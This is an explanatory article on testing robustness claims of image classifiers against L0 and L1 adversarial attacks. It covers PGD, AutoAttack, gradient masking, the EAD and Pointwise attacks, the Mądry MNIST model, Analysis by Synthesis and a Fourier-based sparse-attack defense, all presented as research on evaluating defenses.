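# Testing claims of robustness to L0 and L1 adversarial attacks

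## L0 and L1 robustness claims and how attacks test them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which compute a score for each class on a fixed list (cat, truck, frog and so on) and answer with the class that scores highest. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the altered image be close to the original under some measure of distance and that the model's answer for it differ from the true label. To make a robustness claim, a model's developers name a limit on the changes an attacker may make and report the share of images for which no change within that limit produces a wrong answer.

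Most robustness claims use either the L∞ limit, which caps the largest change to any single number in the image, or the L2 limit, which caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Both let the attacker change the whole image slightly. Sparse attacks instead change a small part of the image, sometimes drastically, and leave the rest alone. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, give broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs as physical examples. The L0 and L1 limits describe such attacks. Stronger attacks by other researchers have weakened or refuted a number of published claims under both limits.

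### The two limits and the box

Most of the experimental results in this field come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. These 3,072 values are the image's coordinates, and researchers scale them to run from 0 to 1.

An L0 limit caps the number of pixels that may change, usually written k, but not how much each one changes. Zhong and Liu count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes. Other work counts each colour value, or coordinate, separately, so the two counts can differ by a factor of three. At k = 20, an attacker can change 60 coordinates under the first convention but only 20 under the second, enough to repaint six pixels completely. A claim of robustness at k = 20 is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether k counts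 pixels or coordinates.

An L1 limit, written ε, caps the sum of the absolute changes over all coordinates, but not the number of coordinates that change. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 12. This allows a sparse change, such as moving 12 coordinates all the way from 0 to 1, but it also allows moving all 3,072 coordinates by about 0.004 each, which is roughly one level on the 256-level scale that image files use for colour.

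Under either limit, every coordinate of the altered image must stay between 0 and 1, which is called the box constraint. A coordinate at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, however much of the budget remains. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, point out that the constraint matters most for L1, because the L1 budget of 12 is far larger than the usual limits of 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞. If an image's coordinates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, each can move by one half on average in a given direction, so a budget of 12 is enough to move about 24 coordinates all the way to 0 or 1. Their exact calculation for the steepest possible step gives a somewhat higher number.

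Some changes to an image fall within both the L0 and L1 limits, but each limit also allows changes that the other forbids. Repainting 20 pixels can produce an L1 change of up to 60, five times the usual limit of 12, while an L1 change of 12 can touch every pixel and so exceed any useful L0 limit. Repainting four pixels produces an L1 change of at most 12, so a model that truly resists every L1 change of up to 12 on some image also resists every change to four of its pixels. The same reasoning doesn't extend to 20 pixels, so a claim of robustness to 20-pixel changes needs a separate test.

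### What a robust accuracy figure measures

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended models, defines robust accuracy as the share of test images on which the model answers correctly for every permitted change. Nobody can compute this share exactly for a network of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning no known method solves it in reasonable time as the network grows.

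Researchers test a robustness claim by running attacks and counting the images that survive, meaning those that the model classifies correctly and for which no attack finds an adversarial example. An image may survive because no adversarial example exists or because the attacks failed to find one, and the count does not distinguish the two. Adding another attack can never raise the count, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. How tight that bound is depends on the best attack in the evaluation. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to refute a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

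A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a particular image alters the model's answer. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robustness, while attacks give an upper bound. The two bounds can be close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a handwritten-digit model trained to be certifiable under an L∞ limit of 0.3. Certificates covered 93.32% of the test images, and the model withstood the attacks on 93.96%, so its true robustness lies within that 0.64-point range. But certificates often understate robustness badly, especially for models not trained to be certifiable, and *RobustBench* omits them for that reason. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that certificates from randomized smoothing,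 which combines a model's answers over many noisy copies of an image, typically cover only changes smaller than those a person would fail to notice. Most robustness claims therefore rest on the upper bound alone.

### One step of projected gradient descent

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The gradient of the loss lists, for every coordinate, how fast the loss would rise if that coordinate increased a little. One step of PGD is then

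x_new = P( x + α · s(g) )

where x is the current image, g the gradient at x, and α the step size. The function s turns the gradient into a direction that suits the limit. For L∞ it keeps only the signs, so that every coordinate moves by the same amount. The steepest direction for L1, if one ignores the box, puts the entire step into the single coordinate with the largest gradient, which makes for slow progress, and practical L1 attacks spread the step over many coordinates. Finally P, the projection, replaces the result with the nearest image that satisfies both the limit and the box constraint.

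A toy image with three coordinates, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and an L1 limit of 0.4 illustrates both parts. Suppose the gradient step raises the first and third coordinates by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.3, giving 1.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The first value breaks the box constraint, and the changes add up to 0.9, which exceeds the L1 limit. The nearest allowed image is 1.0, 0.35 and 0.35. The first coordinate can change by only 0.1 before it reaches the edge of the box, and the remaining 0.3 is split equally between the other two. The attack then computes a new gradient at this image and repeats the process, typically for a hundred steps or more.

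Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD comes close to the best any attack can do with gradients alone. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images, and the final losses clustered together without outliers. They took this as a sign that much better adversarial examples, if they existed, would be hard for any gradient method to find. Their evidence comes from attacks under L∞ limits.

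PGD also gave them a way to defend models, called adversarial training. At each update, PGD finds a harmful version of every training image, and the model learns to classify that version correctly. In their formulation, the attacker maximises the loss over permitted changes, and the trainer minimises that maximum loss over the model's parameters. The method has held up better than competing defences. Croce and Hein list a reported robust accuracy of 47.04% for the CIFAR-10 model from this work, which their own much broader attack reduced to 44.04%.

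According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training scales poorly with model size, lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and gives robustness that doesn't carry over from one kind of limit on image changes to another. In *Mind the Box*, for example, a CIFAR-10 model adversarially trained against L∞ changes classified 88.7% of unaltered images correctly, but only 4.9% of images attacked within an L1 limit of 12.

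### Gradients, queries and attacks made to measure

PGD is a white-box attack because it needs full access to the model to compute gradients. Black-box attacks use only the model's outputs. Square Attack, for example, changes a random square region of the image, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the loss has risen. This takes thousands of queries, but misleading gradients don't affect the attack because it doesn't use gradients.

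An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defense under test. If the defense passes the image through a filter that has no usable derivative, the attacker can run the filter as normal and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defense adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven depended on unusable gradients. Using techniques like these, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Defenders then began to run adaptive attacks of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defenses, although the designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated, because each needs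 tuning to the defense.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published the same year, is nevertheless automatic. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, two of them improved versions of PGD. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 defended models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not a conclusive one, and *RobustBench* accepts adaptive attacks as corrections to its scores. A fixed test catches careless evaluations with little effort. Passing it is weak evidence of robustness, and the evidence is weaker the more a defense differs from the models on which the test has been shown to work.

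### Why several attacks together beat the best of them

AutoAttack is an ensemble that runs several attacks on the same images and counts an image as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. Robust accuracy under an ensemble can therefore be lower than under each of its attacks alone. The invented example below has ten images. A "w" marks the first image, which the model misclassifies without any attack. A cross marks an image that the attack breaks, and a dash marks one that survives.

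| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | w | x | x | x | x | – | – | – | – | – | 50% |
| Attack B | w | – | – | x | x | x | x | – | – | – | 50% |
| Attack C | w | – | x | – | – | – | x | x | – | – | 60% |
| Ensemble | w | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | – | – | 20% |

Attack C looks the weakest, but it breaks image 8, which neither of the other attacks can break. Reporting only the best single attack would give a robust accuracy of 50%, even though the same runs already show that it is at most 20%.

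Real gaps tend to be narrower, though they can be large enough to matter. One CIFAR-10 defense in Croce and Hein's study was reported to have 66.9% robust accuracy. AutoAttack's four attacks left 69.6%, 66.8%, 29.7% and 29.1% when run separately, and 26.9% together, so two of the four would have confirmed the original claim. Single attacks can also overstate robustness under L0 limits. For a standard classifier on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 42.7%, 23.9% and 20.0% under three attacks limited to 20 pixels, and 17.6% under their union.

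An image needs to be broken only once, so evaluators run attacks in sequence and give each attack only the images that have not yet been broken. In the table, attack A runs on nine images, B on the five that remain and C on three, which makes 17 runs instead of the 27 in the full grid. The order affects the total compute but not the final figure, so it is best to put fast and effective attacks first. However, a sequence gives no standalone figure for the later attacks, so a reader cannot tell whether a black-box attack near the end would have beaten the gradient attacks before it. That comparison is one of the most useful diagnostics available.

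### Gradient masking and its signs

A model masks its gradients when they fail to point towards adversarial examples that exist. Gradient-based attacks then fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, so the measured robust accuracy is too high.

Gradient masking sometimes results from rounding. If a model assigns almost all probability to one class, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model of this kind. Their improved PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. Switching to a loss that does not depend on the overall scale of the scores lowered it to 41.16%. In other cases, masking develops during training without being caused by any design feature, and the developers may not know about it.

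The best-known warning sign is a black-box attack that does better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has plus the gradient, so doing worse than random search suggests that the gradient is hindering the attack. Croce and colleagues added an automatic warning for this to AutoAttack, which appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what AutoAttack's white-box attacks achieved. They had in mind a defense with a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack cut it to 18.50%, mostly through Square Attack, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut it further to 7.40%.

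Another sign is that extra attack steps do not help. An attack that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one should beat an attack that takes a single large step. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared the two on models with various defenses. One model had been adversarially trained with a one-step attack at an L∞ limit of 16/255. Its accuracy was 71.0% on unaltered images, 88.5% under the same one-step attack, and zero under PGD at the same limit. The model had learned to resist only the one-step attack. A check that only adds steps to PGD is harder to interpret. If accuracy stops falling, the attack may have found all the adversarial examples that exist within the limit, or it may be stuck. Croce and Hein show that a badly chosen step size alone can make PGD level off early.

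The third sign of masking is accuracy that stays too high when the evaluator raises the perturbation limit. A larger limit should break more images, and with no limit every classifier should fall to zero accuracy, because the attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey. Gomes tested Adversarial Interpolation, a published CIFAR-10 defense. Under PGD, its accuracy was 73.5% at a limit of 8/255, 70.0% at 16/255, and 4.0% with no limit. AutoAttack reduced it to 39.0% at 8/255. A model without signs of masking fell from 65.0% to 37.0% to zero over the same three limits.

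None of these signs is conclusive, and a model that shows none of them may still be vulnerable to an untried attack. But they are easy to check and can help an evaluator decide where to look harder. A 2024 case illustrates this. The defense "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" feeds a classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes predictions from several of its internal layers, and merges them with a rule called CrossMax. ("Ensemble" here refers to predictions inside the model, not to attacks.) Under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with a hundred classes.

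Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, began with two tests for masking. First, they plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the space around an image. The surface was full of spikes and became much smoother when they switched off the randomness. Second, as a unit test of the original attack, they retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack on the modified model. The attack found these examples only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real model were weak evidence that the model was robust.

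Then they built an adaptive attack from known techniques. Ordinary PGD with 500 steps lowered CIFAR-10 robust accuracy to 54.0%. Attacking a copy of the model that replaced CrossMax with a plain average, then testing the resulting images on the real model, lowered it to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the random noise lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100 the same sequence ended at 13.8%. The tests used 100 images, so the sampling error is a few percentage points, much smaller than the drop in accuracy.

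Their first version had its own error, a bug that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. One of the defense's authors found it. For the corrected version, they saved the altered images to disk and had a separate script check them against the original defense. An attack that breaks the rules makes a model look weaker than it is, so a low robustness figure needs checking too.

### Why sparse limits are harder

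Most of these methods were developed for L∞ and L2, and they work less well under sparse limits. L0 is the harder of the two, partly because the set of allowed images is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its members can leave the set. If two altered images each have 20 changed pixels, with none in common, the image halfway between them has 40 changed pixels and lies outside the limit. PGD moves in small steps and uses projection to return to the allowed set. Under L0, the projection keeps the k pixels with the largest changes and resets all others. A newly changed pixel has moved only slightly after one step, so the projection tends to reset it and keep pixels that have been changing for longer. Zhong and Liu report that a direct adaptation of PGD to L0 very often gets stuck this way. Trying every combination is impractical because there are about 5 × 10^41 ways to choose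 20 pixels out of 1,024.

Large changes to a pixel also make gradients less accurate as a guide. A gradient describes the effect of a small change to a coordinate, but an L0 limit allows a pixel to go from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the resulting error in the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. If λ measures how fast the gradient changes as one pixel moves, the predicted effect of a full change to that pixel on the margin can be off by up to 3λ/2 on a colour image. The bound grows with the square of the change, so under an L∞ limit of 8/255, where the pixel moves by at most 0.031 per channel, the possible error is about a thousand times smaller. An attacker could change a pixel in small steps and recompute the gradient along the way, but must first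 choose which of the 1,024 pixels to change, and that choice depends on predictions about full changes.

L1 avoids the first problem because its set of allowed images is convex, even when restricted to valid pixel values. But the shape of that set still favors concentrated changes. A budget of 12 can be spread over two dozen coordinates or three thousand, and a PGD attack that changes a fixed number of coordinates per step explores only some of these options. Gradient attacks have therefore been less dependable for L0 and L1 than for other norms, and the two standard ensembles, L1-AutoAttack for L1 and Sparse-AutoAttack for L0, both include a random search that doesn't use gradients.

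## MNIST models under L1 and L0 attacks, 2017 to 2019

In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues released a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and invited other researchers to break it. They never claimed that it could resist sparse attacks. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels (28 by 28) with one value each, so an L0 limit is the same whether it counts pixels or coordinates. Nearly all the values are close to 0 (the black background) or close to 1 (the white pen stroke).

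### What the developers claimed

Mądry and colleagues trained the model on PGD attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.3. It correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered test images and 89.3% under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. Attackers in the public challenge had to stay within the same L∞ limit.

They also ran PGD under L2 limits but said nothing about L1 or L0. They reported that the model kept good accuracy even at an L2 limit of 4.5, though they stressed that they had trained it only for L∞.

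Later attacks showed that the model was much weaker outside its training limit than PGD had suggested. With PGD, the median change needed to fool the model had an L2 size of more than 5. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) found a median of 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final answer and no gradients. A later attack, described in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), reached 1.15, while the widely used gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner needed 3.24.

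### The elastic-net attack

The first L1 test of the model used EAD, short for elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, had published a month earlier. EAD is a minimum-norm attack: it searches for the smallest change that fools the model, not for any success within a fixed limit. For an original image x₀ and a wrong class t that the attacker wants the model to choose, it solves

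minimise c · f(x, t) + β · ‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂², with every coordinate of x between 0 and 1

The first term favours changes that fool the model. The function f is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, and it stops falling once t leads by a chosen margin κ. A larger κ produces images that the model misclassifies more confidently, but it requires a larger change. The other two terms penalise the L1 size and the squared L2 size of the change, a combination that statisticians call an elastic net. The constant c sets the weight of the first term relative to the other two, and the attack tries several values of it. With β = 0, the L1 term disappears and the attack reduces to Carlini and Wagner's.

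The L1 term makes the change sparse because it pulls each changed pixel toward its original value with the same force β, however small the change. A pixel that contributes little to fooling the model therefore returns all the way to its original value. With only the squared L2 penalty, many pixels would end up slightly changed, because its pull weakens as a pixel approaches its original value.

Ordinary gradient descent handles this badly, because the L1 penalty has a kink at zero change. EAD therefore splits each iteration in two. It first takes a gradient step on the other two terms, which gives an intermediate image z. Then it applies a shrinkage step to each coordinate:

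- If z is above the original value by more than β, subtract β, and cap the result at 1.
- If z is below the original value by more than β, add β, and raise the result to 0 if it is negative.
- If z is within β of the original value, restore the original value exactly.

With β = 0.01, a gradient step that raises a black background pixel from 0 to 0.008 has no effect, because the shrinkage step returns it to 0. If the gradient step raises the pixel to 0.05, the shrinkage step lowers it to 0.04. A pixel can leave its original value only if a single gradient step moves it by more than β, which never happens for most pixels.

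Chen and colleagues first tried Carlini and Wagner's method of enforcing the box constraint, which rewrites each pixel as a smooth function of an unrestricted variable. With this method, changing β made almost no difference to the resulting images, so they turned to shrinkage.

### The 2017 test of the Mądry model

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used a transfer attack instead of running EAD directly on the Mądry model. They trained three undefended networks with the same architecture, built adversarial examples that fooled all three, and checked whether the same images also fooled the Mądry model. They used 1,000 random test images.

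When any wrong answer counted as a success, EAD with κ = 30 fooled the model on 94.5% of images, with a mean L1 change of 34.3. With κ = 50 it fooled the model on 99.6%, with a mean of 57.7. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 71.3% and 99.1% at the same settings, with larger mean L1 changes of 51.0 and 78.7. PGD matched the best success rates only when Sharma and Chen raised its L∞ limit to 0.8. Its mean L1 change was then 270.5, enough to cover the digit in visible noise.

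These results don't contradict the original claim, because the most heavily changed pixel in the EAD images at κ = 30 moved by 0.97 on average, far beyond the challenge's limit of 0.3. Sharma and Chen argued that the L∞ limit is a poor measure of what people see, since a few large changes can be less noticeable than faint noise everywhere. They also tried retraining the model at larger L∞ limits as a remedy. At 0.4, training failed, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 11.35%, the score a classifier gets by labeling every image "1".

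The test measures L1 robustness only loosely. It set no L1 limit, so its success rates can't be converted into a robust accuracy, and the average change of 34 is more than three times the limit of 10 that later work used on MNIST. The distances are also inflated because a transfer attack needs a high κ to work on a model it wasn't built on, and a high κ pushes the change well past the minimum. An attack run directly on the model would probably need a much smaller change.

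### The Pointwise Attack

Schott and colleagues supplied such an attack in May 2018. Their Pointwise Attack tries to change as few pixels as possible and, like the Boundary Attack, uses only the model's final answer. It works backwards from an image that the model already gets wrong:

1. Turn randomly chosen pixels fully black or fully white, adding more until the model misclassifies the image.
2. Go through the changed pixels one at a time and restore each to its original value. If the model's answer is still wrong, keep the restoration. If the answer becomes correct, put the change back.
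3. Repeat step 2 until a complete pass restores nothing.

A second pass can restore pixels that the first could not, because the effect of one pixel depends on which others are still changed. When the attack ends, restoring any one of the remaining changed pixels would make the model's answer correct again. A different set elsewhere in the image may still cause a wrong answer with fewer changed pixels, so Schott and colleagues ran the attack ten times per image from different random noise and kept the best result.

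They combined it with a simpler attack that only adds noise. For each model, they reported the median number of pixel changes needed to fool it and its robust accuracy when at most 12 pixels could be changed.

| Model | Median pixels to fool it | Robust accuracy at 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 9 | 19% |
| Undefended network with pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 11 | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour (answers with the class of the most similar training image) | 10 | 34% |
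| Mądry model | 4 | 0% |
| Analysis by Synthesis | 22 | 78% |
| Binary Analysis by Synthesis | 36 | 82% |

The Mądry model was the least robust. Changing four of an image's 784 pixels was enough to fool it on half the images, and changing 12 was enough on all of them. Training against small changes to every pixel had made the model more vulnerable to large changes in a few. Random noise, with no pixels restored afterwards, fooled it at a median of 13.5 changed pixels, compared with 44 for the undefended network.

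### Analysis by Synthesis

The two models at the bottom of the table are Schott and colleagues' own defense. Analysis by Synthesis, or ABS, classifies a digit by trying to redraw it. It contains ten generators, one per digit, each of which turns a list of eight numbers z into an image. For a test image x, the model looks for the z that lets each generator come closest to x, and scores class c by

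score_c(x) = max over z of ( − ‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / 2σ² − D(z) )

where G_c(z) is the redrawn image, σ is a fixed constant, and D(z) is a penalty for values of z that are unusual in the training data. The class with the best score wins. To find a good z, the model evaluates 8,000 random candidates and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. Binary ABS also rounds every pixel of the test image to 0 or 1 first.

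There is reason to expect some robustness to sparse attacks. The generators draw pixel values between 0 and 1, so changing one pixel of x can alter the squared distance to any redrawn image by at most 1. This limits how far a single pixel can move a score, and an ordinary network has no such limit.

But the L0 figures for ABS are less reliable than they look. Schott and colleagues ran only two attacks on it under L0, the noise attack and the Pointwise Attack. Under L2 they ran eight, including one designed for ABS that moves the image towards the output of the generator for another digit. Their mathematical guarantee doesn't help, because it covers L2 changes of up to 0.69 on average, and turning one black pixel white is an L2 change of 1. They acknowledged that the lack of usable gradients might give ABS an unfair advantage, said they could not rule out stronger attacks, and promised to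 release the trained model so that others could test it.

The follow-up work from 2019 did not include that test. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) included ABS in a comparison of MNIST models, but it copied the published figures for ABS, labeled them upper bounds, and ran no new attacks on it. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced stronger L0 attacks and ran them on several MNIST models, but not on ABS.

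Results on other models suggest that the ABS figures are too high. On an MNIST model adversarially trained for L2, the Pointwise Attack left a robust accuracy of 73.0% at 15 pixels. CornerSearch, a black-box attack that samples combinations of the most damaging single-pixel changes, left 55.4%, and PGD₀, a version of PGD for L0 limits, left 34.0%. The gap between the first two attacks was similar on an undefended network, where the Pointwise Attack left 25.6% and CornerSearch left 9.2%. If switching to CornerSearch lowered the accuracy of ABS by as much, its 78% would drop to about 60%. This is a guess based on other models, and ABS may behave differently because it caps each pixel's influence. Until someone reruns the test, 78% and 82% are upper bounds that rest on one serious attack.

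### Why gradients fail on the Mądry model

The choice of attack mattered far more for the Mądry model. Croce and Hein tested the released version with attacks that could change at most 15 pixels. Robust accuracy was 96.0% under SparseFool, a white-box attack that uses L1 distance as a stand-in for the number of pixels changed. It was 60.0% under PGD₀, 1.6% under the Pointwise Attack, and 0% under CornerSearch. An evaluator who used only SparseFool would have concluded that the model was almost perfectly robust to sparse attacks.

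Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the problem to the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that the trained model used only three of the layer's 32 filters, and that each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter only compares one pixel with a threshold, so it cannot detect edges or strokes. Its output is zero up to the threshold, and beyond it the output is the excess multiplied by the filter's weight. In one version of the model, Tramèr and Boneh found two filters with a threshold of 0.3 and weights of about 0.6 and 1.34, and a third with a threshold of 0.7 and a weight of about 0.86.

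Adversarial training produced filters well suited to the attack used in training. An L∞ attacker with a limit of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, and all three filters still output zero at that value. Even if the attacker turns the entire background dark grey, these filters output zero across it.

A sparse attacker can raise the same pixel to 1, which makes the output of the filter with weight 1.34 jump from 0 to 0.94. But the filter's output stays at 0 for pixel values between 0 and 0.3, so its derivative at the starting point is zero for every background pixel, whether turning that pixel white would ruin the classification or do nothing. The little gradient that remains comes from filters with tiny weights, so a gradient attack has no useful information about which pixels to change. The Pointwise Attack doesn't need this information, because it starts with pixels already above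 the threshold.

Tramèr and Boneh checked this explanation by plotting the loss between an image, the result of a gradient attack and the result of a gradient-free one. The loss surface was flat with sudden jumps, and the gradient-free attacks had succeeded in directions that PGD never explored. Earlier researchers had attributed PGD's failure here to the model's small gradients. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients should also hurt L∞ attacks, which work on this model. Thresholding accounts for both facts, since an L∞ attack within 0.3 never has to cross one of the jumps.

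They trained their own model with the same architecture and L∞ limit, and measured the effect on it using 1,000 test images. In the table below, the robust accuracies for the first three limits come from their experiments. The last row comes from Croce and Hein, who used 500 images to test the models that Mądry and colleagues had released.

| Limit | Undefended, gradient attack | Undefended, gradient-free attack | L∞-trained, gradient attack | L∞-trained, gradient-free attack |
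|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| L2, 2 | 11.0% | 31.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| L1, 10 | 13.0% | 72.1% | 66.9% | 15.0% |
| L0, 15 pixels | 3.6% | 25.6% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

The gradient attack in the L1 row is SLIDE, Tramèr and Boneh's L1 version of PGD, and the gradient-free attack is the Pointwise Attack, with any result over the limit discarded. Gradients help under all four limits on the undefended network, as expected, but only under L∞ on the L∞-trained network. Since the gradient attacks work well on an undefended network of the same design, bad settings probably don't explain their failure on the L∞-trained one.

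Under all the L1 attacks combined, the L∞-trained model had 12.1% accuracy and the undefended network had 12.4%. The defense therefore did not improve robustness to L1 attacks and only caused SLIDE to overestimate it, at 66.9%.

Schott and colleagues describe the Mądry model as overfitted to L∞. Tramèr and Boneh find this somewhat unfair, and they seem right, because the model does exactly what its developers trained it to do. But it would be a mistake to treat the 66.9%, or PGD's L2 results, as evidence that this training also made the model robust to attacks it wasn't trained against.

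Tramèr and Boneh trained a model directly against L1 attacks, and it kept 78.5% accuracy under all their L1 attacks combined. Its accuracy was 78.6% under SLIDE and 91.6% under the Pointwise Attack, so it shows no sign of masking. They were surprised that this worked, because thresholding would have defeated the gradient attacks used in training and given a lower training loss. The training process happened not to find it. Adversarial training with a gradient attack rewards any way of resisting that attack, including masking.

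### Near-binary images

Thresholding works so well on MNIST because the images are almost binary. If a pixel is exactly 0 or 1, rounding it at 0.5 removes any change smaller than 0.5. Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary network on rounded images, with no adversarial training, and its median L∞ distance was 0.34, the same as the Mądry model's. Its robust accuracy at a limit of 0.3 was 64%, compared with 88% for the Mądry model, so adversarial training did help. Mądry and colleagues report that when they built the learned tricks into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image. Still, a good L∞ score on MNIST is weak evidence that a model has learned what digits look like.

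Rounding offers little protection against sparse attacks, because the attacker can push a pixel past any threshold. In the L0 results above, it raised the median only from 9 pixels to 11. Under an L1 limit, it can even help the attacker, because a black pixel only has to reach 0.5 to be rounded to white. A budget of 10 can then turn 20 black pixels white instead of 10.

Photographs have pixel values spread across the whole range, so no threshold separates signal from attack as cleanly as in MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh also trained a CIFAR-10 model against L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and attacked it at an L1 limit of about 7.8. SLIDE reduced its accuracy to 19.4% and the Pointwise Attack to 52.7%. SLIDE is normally the stronger of the two when a model's gradients aren't masked. The staircase in the Mądry model therefore clearly illustrates how masking can arise, but it isn't a reason to expect the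 same mechanism in models for natural images. ABS has not carried over to natural images either. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of unaltered test images correctly.

Tramèr and Boneh nevertheless argue against dropping MNIST as a benchmark. Separate models can resist L1, L2 or L∞ attacks on it, but Tramèr and Boneh could not train one model to resist all three. They doubt that methods that fail on images this simple will succeed on harder ones.

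## A Fourier-based defense against L0 attacks and its adaptive test

Analysis by Synthesis resists sparse attacks by limiting how much one pixel can change a score. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, instead proposed a defense that estimates which pixels an attacker has changed, removes the changes, and passes the repaired image to an ordinary network. The defense came with a mathematical guarantee, and it kept accuracy above 75% when an attack changed 55 pixels of an MNIST digit. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues fooled it by changing about 15 pixels.

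### Separating the image from the attack

The discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns, from uniform grey to a fine checkerboard. The 784 pixels of an MNIST image become 784 weights, called coefficients, which carry the same information. In most natural images, a few large coefficients account for nearly all of the image, which is why JPEG compression works. Bafna and colleagues kept only the 40 largest coefficients of each MNIST image and the 35 largest for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images of the same size. Training on these compressed images reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on MNIST and less than 2.5 on Fashion-MNIST.

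A change to a single pixel, by contrast, spreads thinly over all the patterns. An attacked image is therefore the sum of a part that is sparse in frequency and a part that is sparse in pixels, and an algorithm can try to separate them. Compression alone doesn't separate them, because a large enough change to one pixel also alters the largest coefficients.

The defense uses an algorithm called iterative hard thresholding. Let y be the attacked image, m the number of coefficients to keep, and k the number of changed pixels that the defender allows for. The algorithm starts by assuming no change and then repeats two steps:

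1. Subtract the estimated change from y, transform the result, and keep the m largest coefficients. This gives a new estimate of the clean image.
2. Subtract the estimated clean image from y and keep the k largest differences. This gives a new estimate of the attacker's change.

For example, a single pattern, uniform grey, fully describes a row of eight pixels that all have the value 0.5 (m = 1). An attacker raises the last pixel to 1. The first estimate of the clean image is the average, 0.5625 everywhere, which is where plain compression would stop. The last pixel differs from this estimate by 0.4375, far more than any other, so the algorithm attributes that amount to the attacker and subtracts it. The average is then 0.508, and another round brings it to 0.501.

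### What the theorem guarantees

Bafna and colleagues proved that the algorithm comes close to the compressed version of the original image. Suppose that the coefficients outside the m largest make up at most a fraction ε of the image's L2 size. After enough rounds,

‖recovered image − compressed original‖₂ ≤ C · √(mk/n) · ε · ‖x‖₂

where x is the original image, n is its number of pixels and C is an unspecified constant. The bound holds whichever k pixels the attacker picks and however far they move, so the defender needs to know only how many there are.

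The theorem requires k to be small compared with n/m, which is about 20 on MNIST, but the experiments used k up to 55. With the proof's constants, even one changed pixel is too many at this image size. The proof requires that any 3m patterns, here 120, capture no more than about 4% of a single pixel's energy (its squared size), but the best 120 of 784 patterns always capture at least 15%. The theorem is informative for much larger images that are just as sparse, but on MNIST the evidence for the defense comes from experiments.

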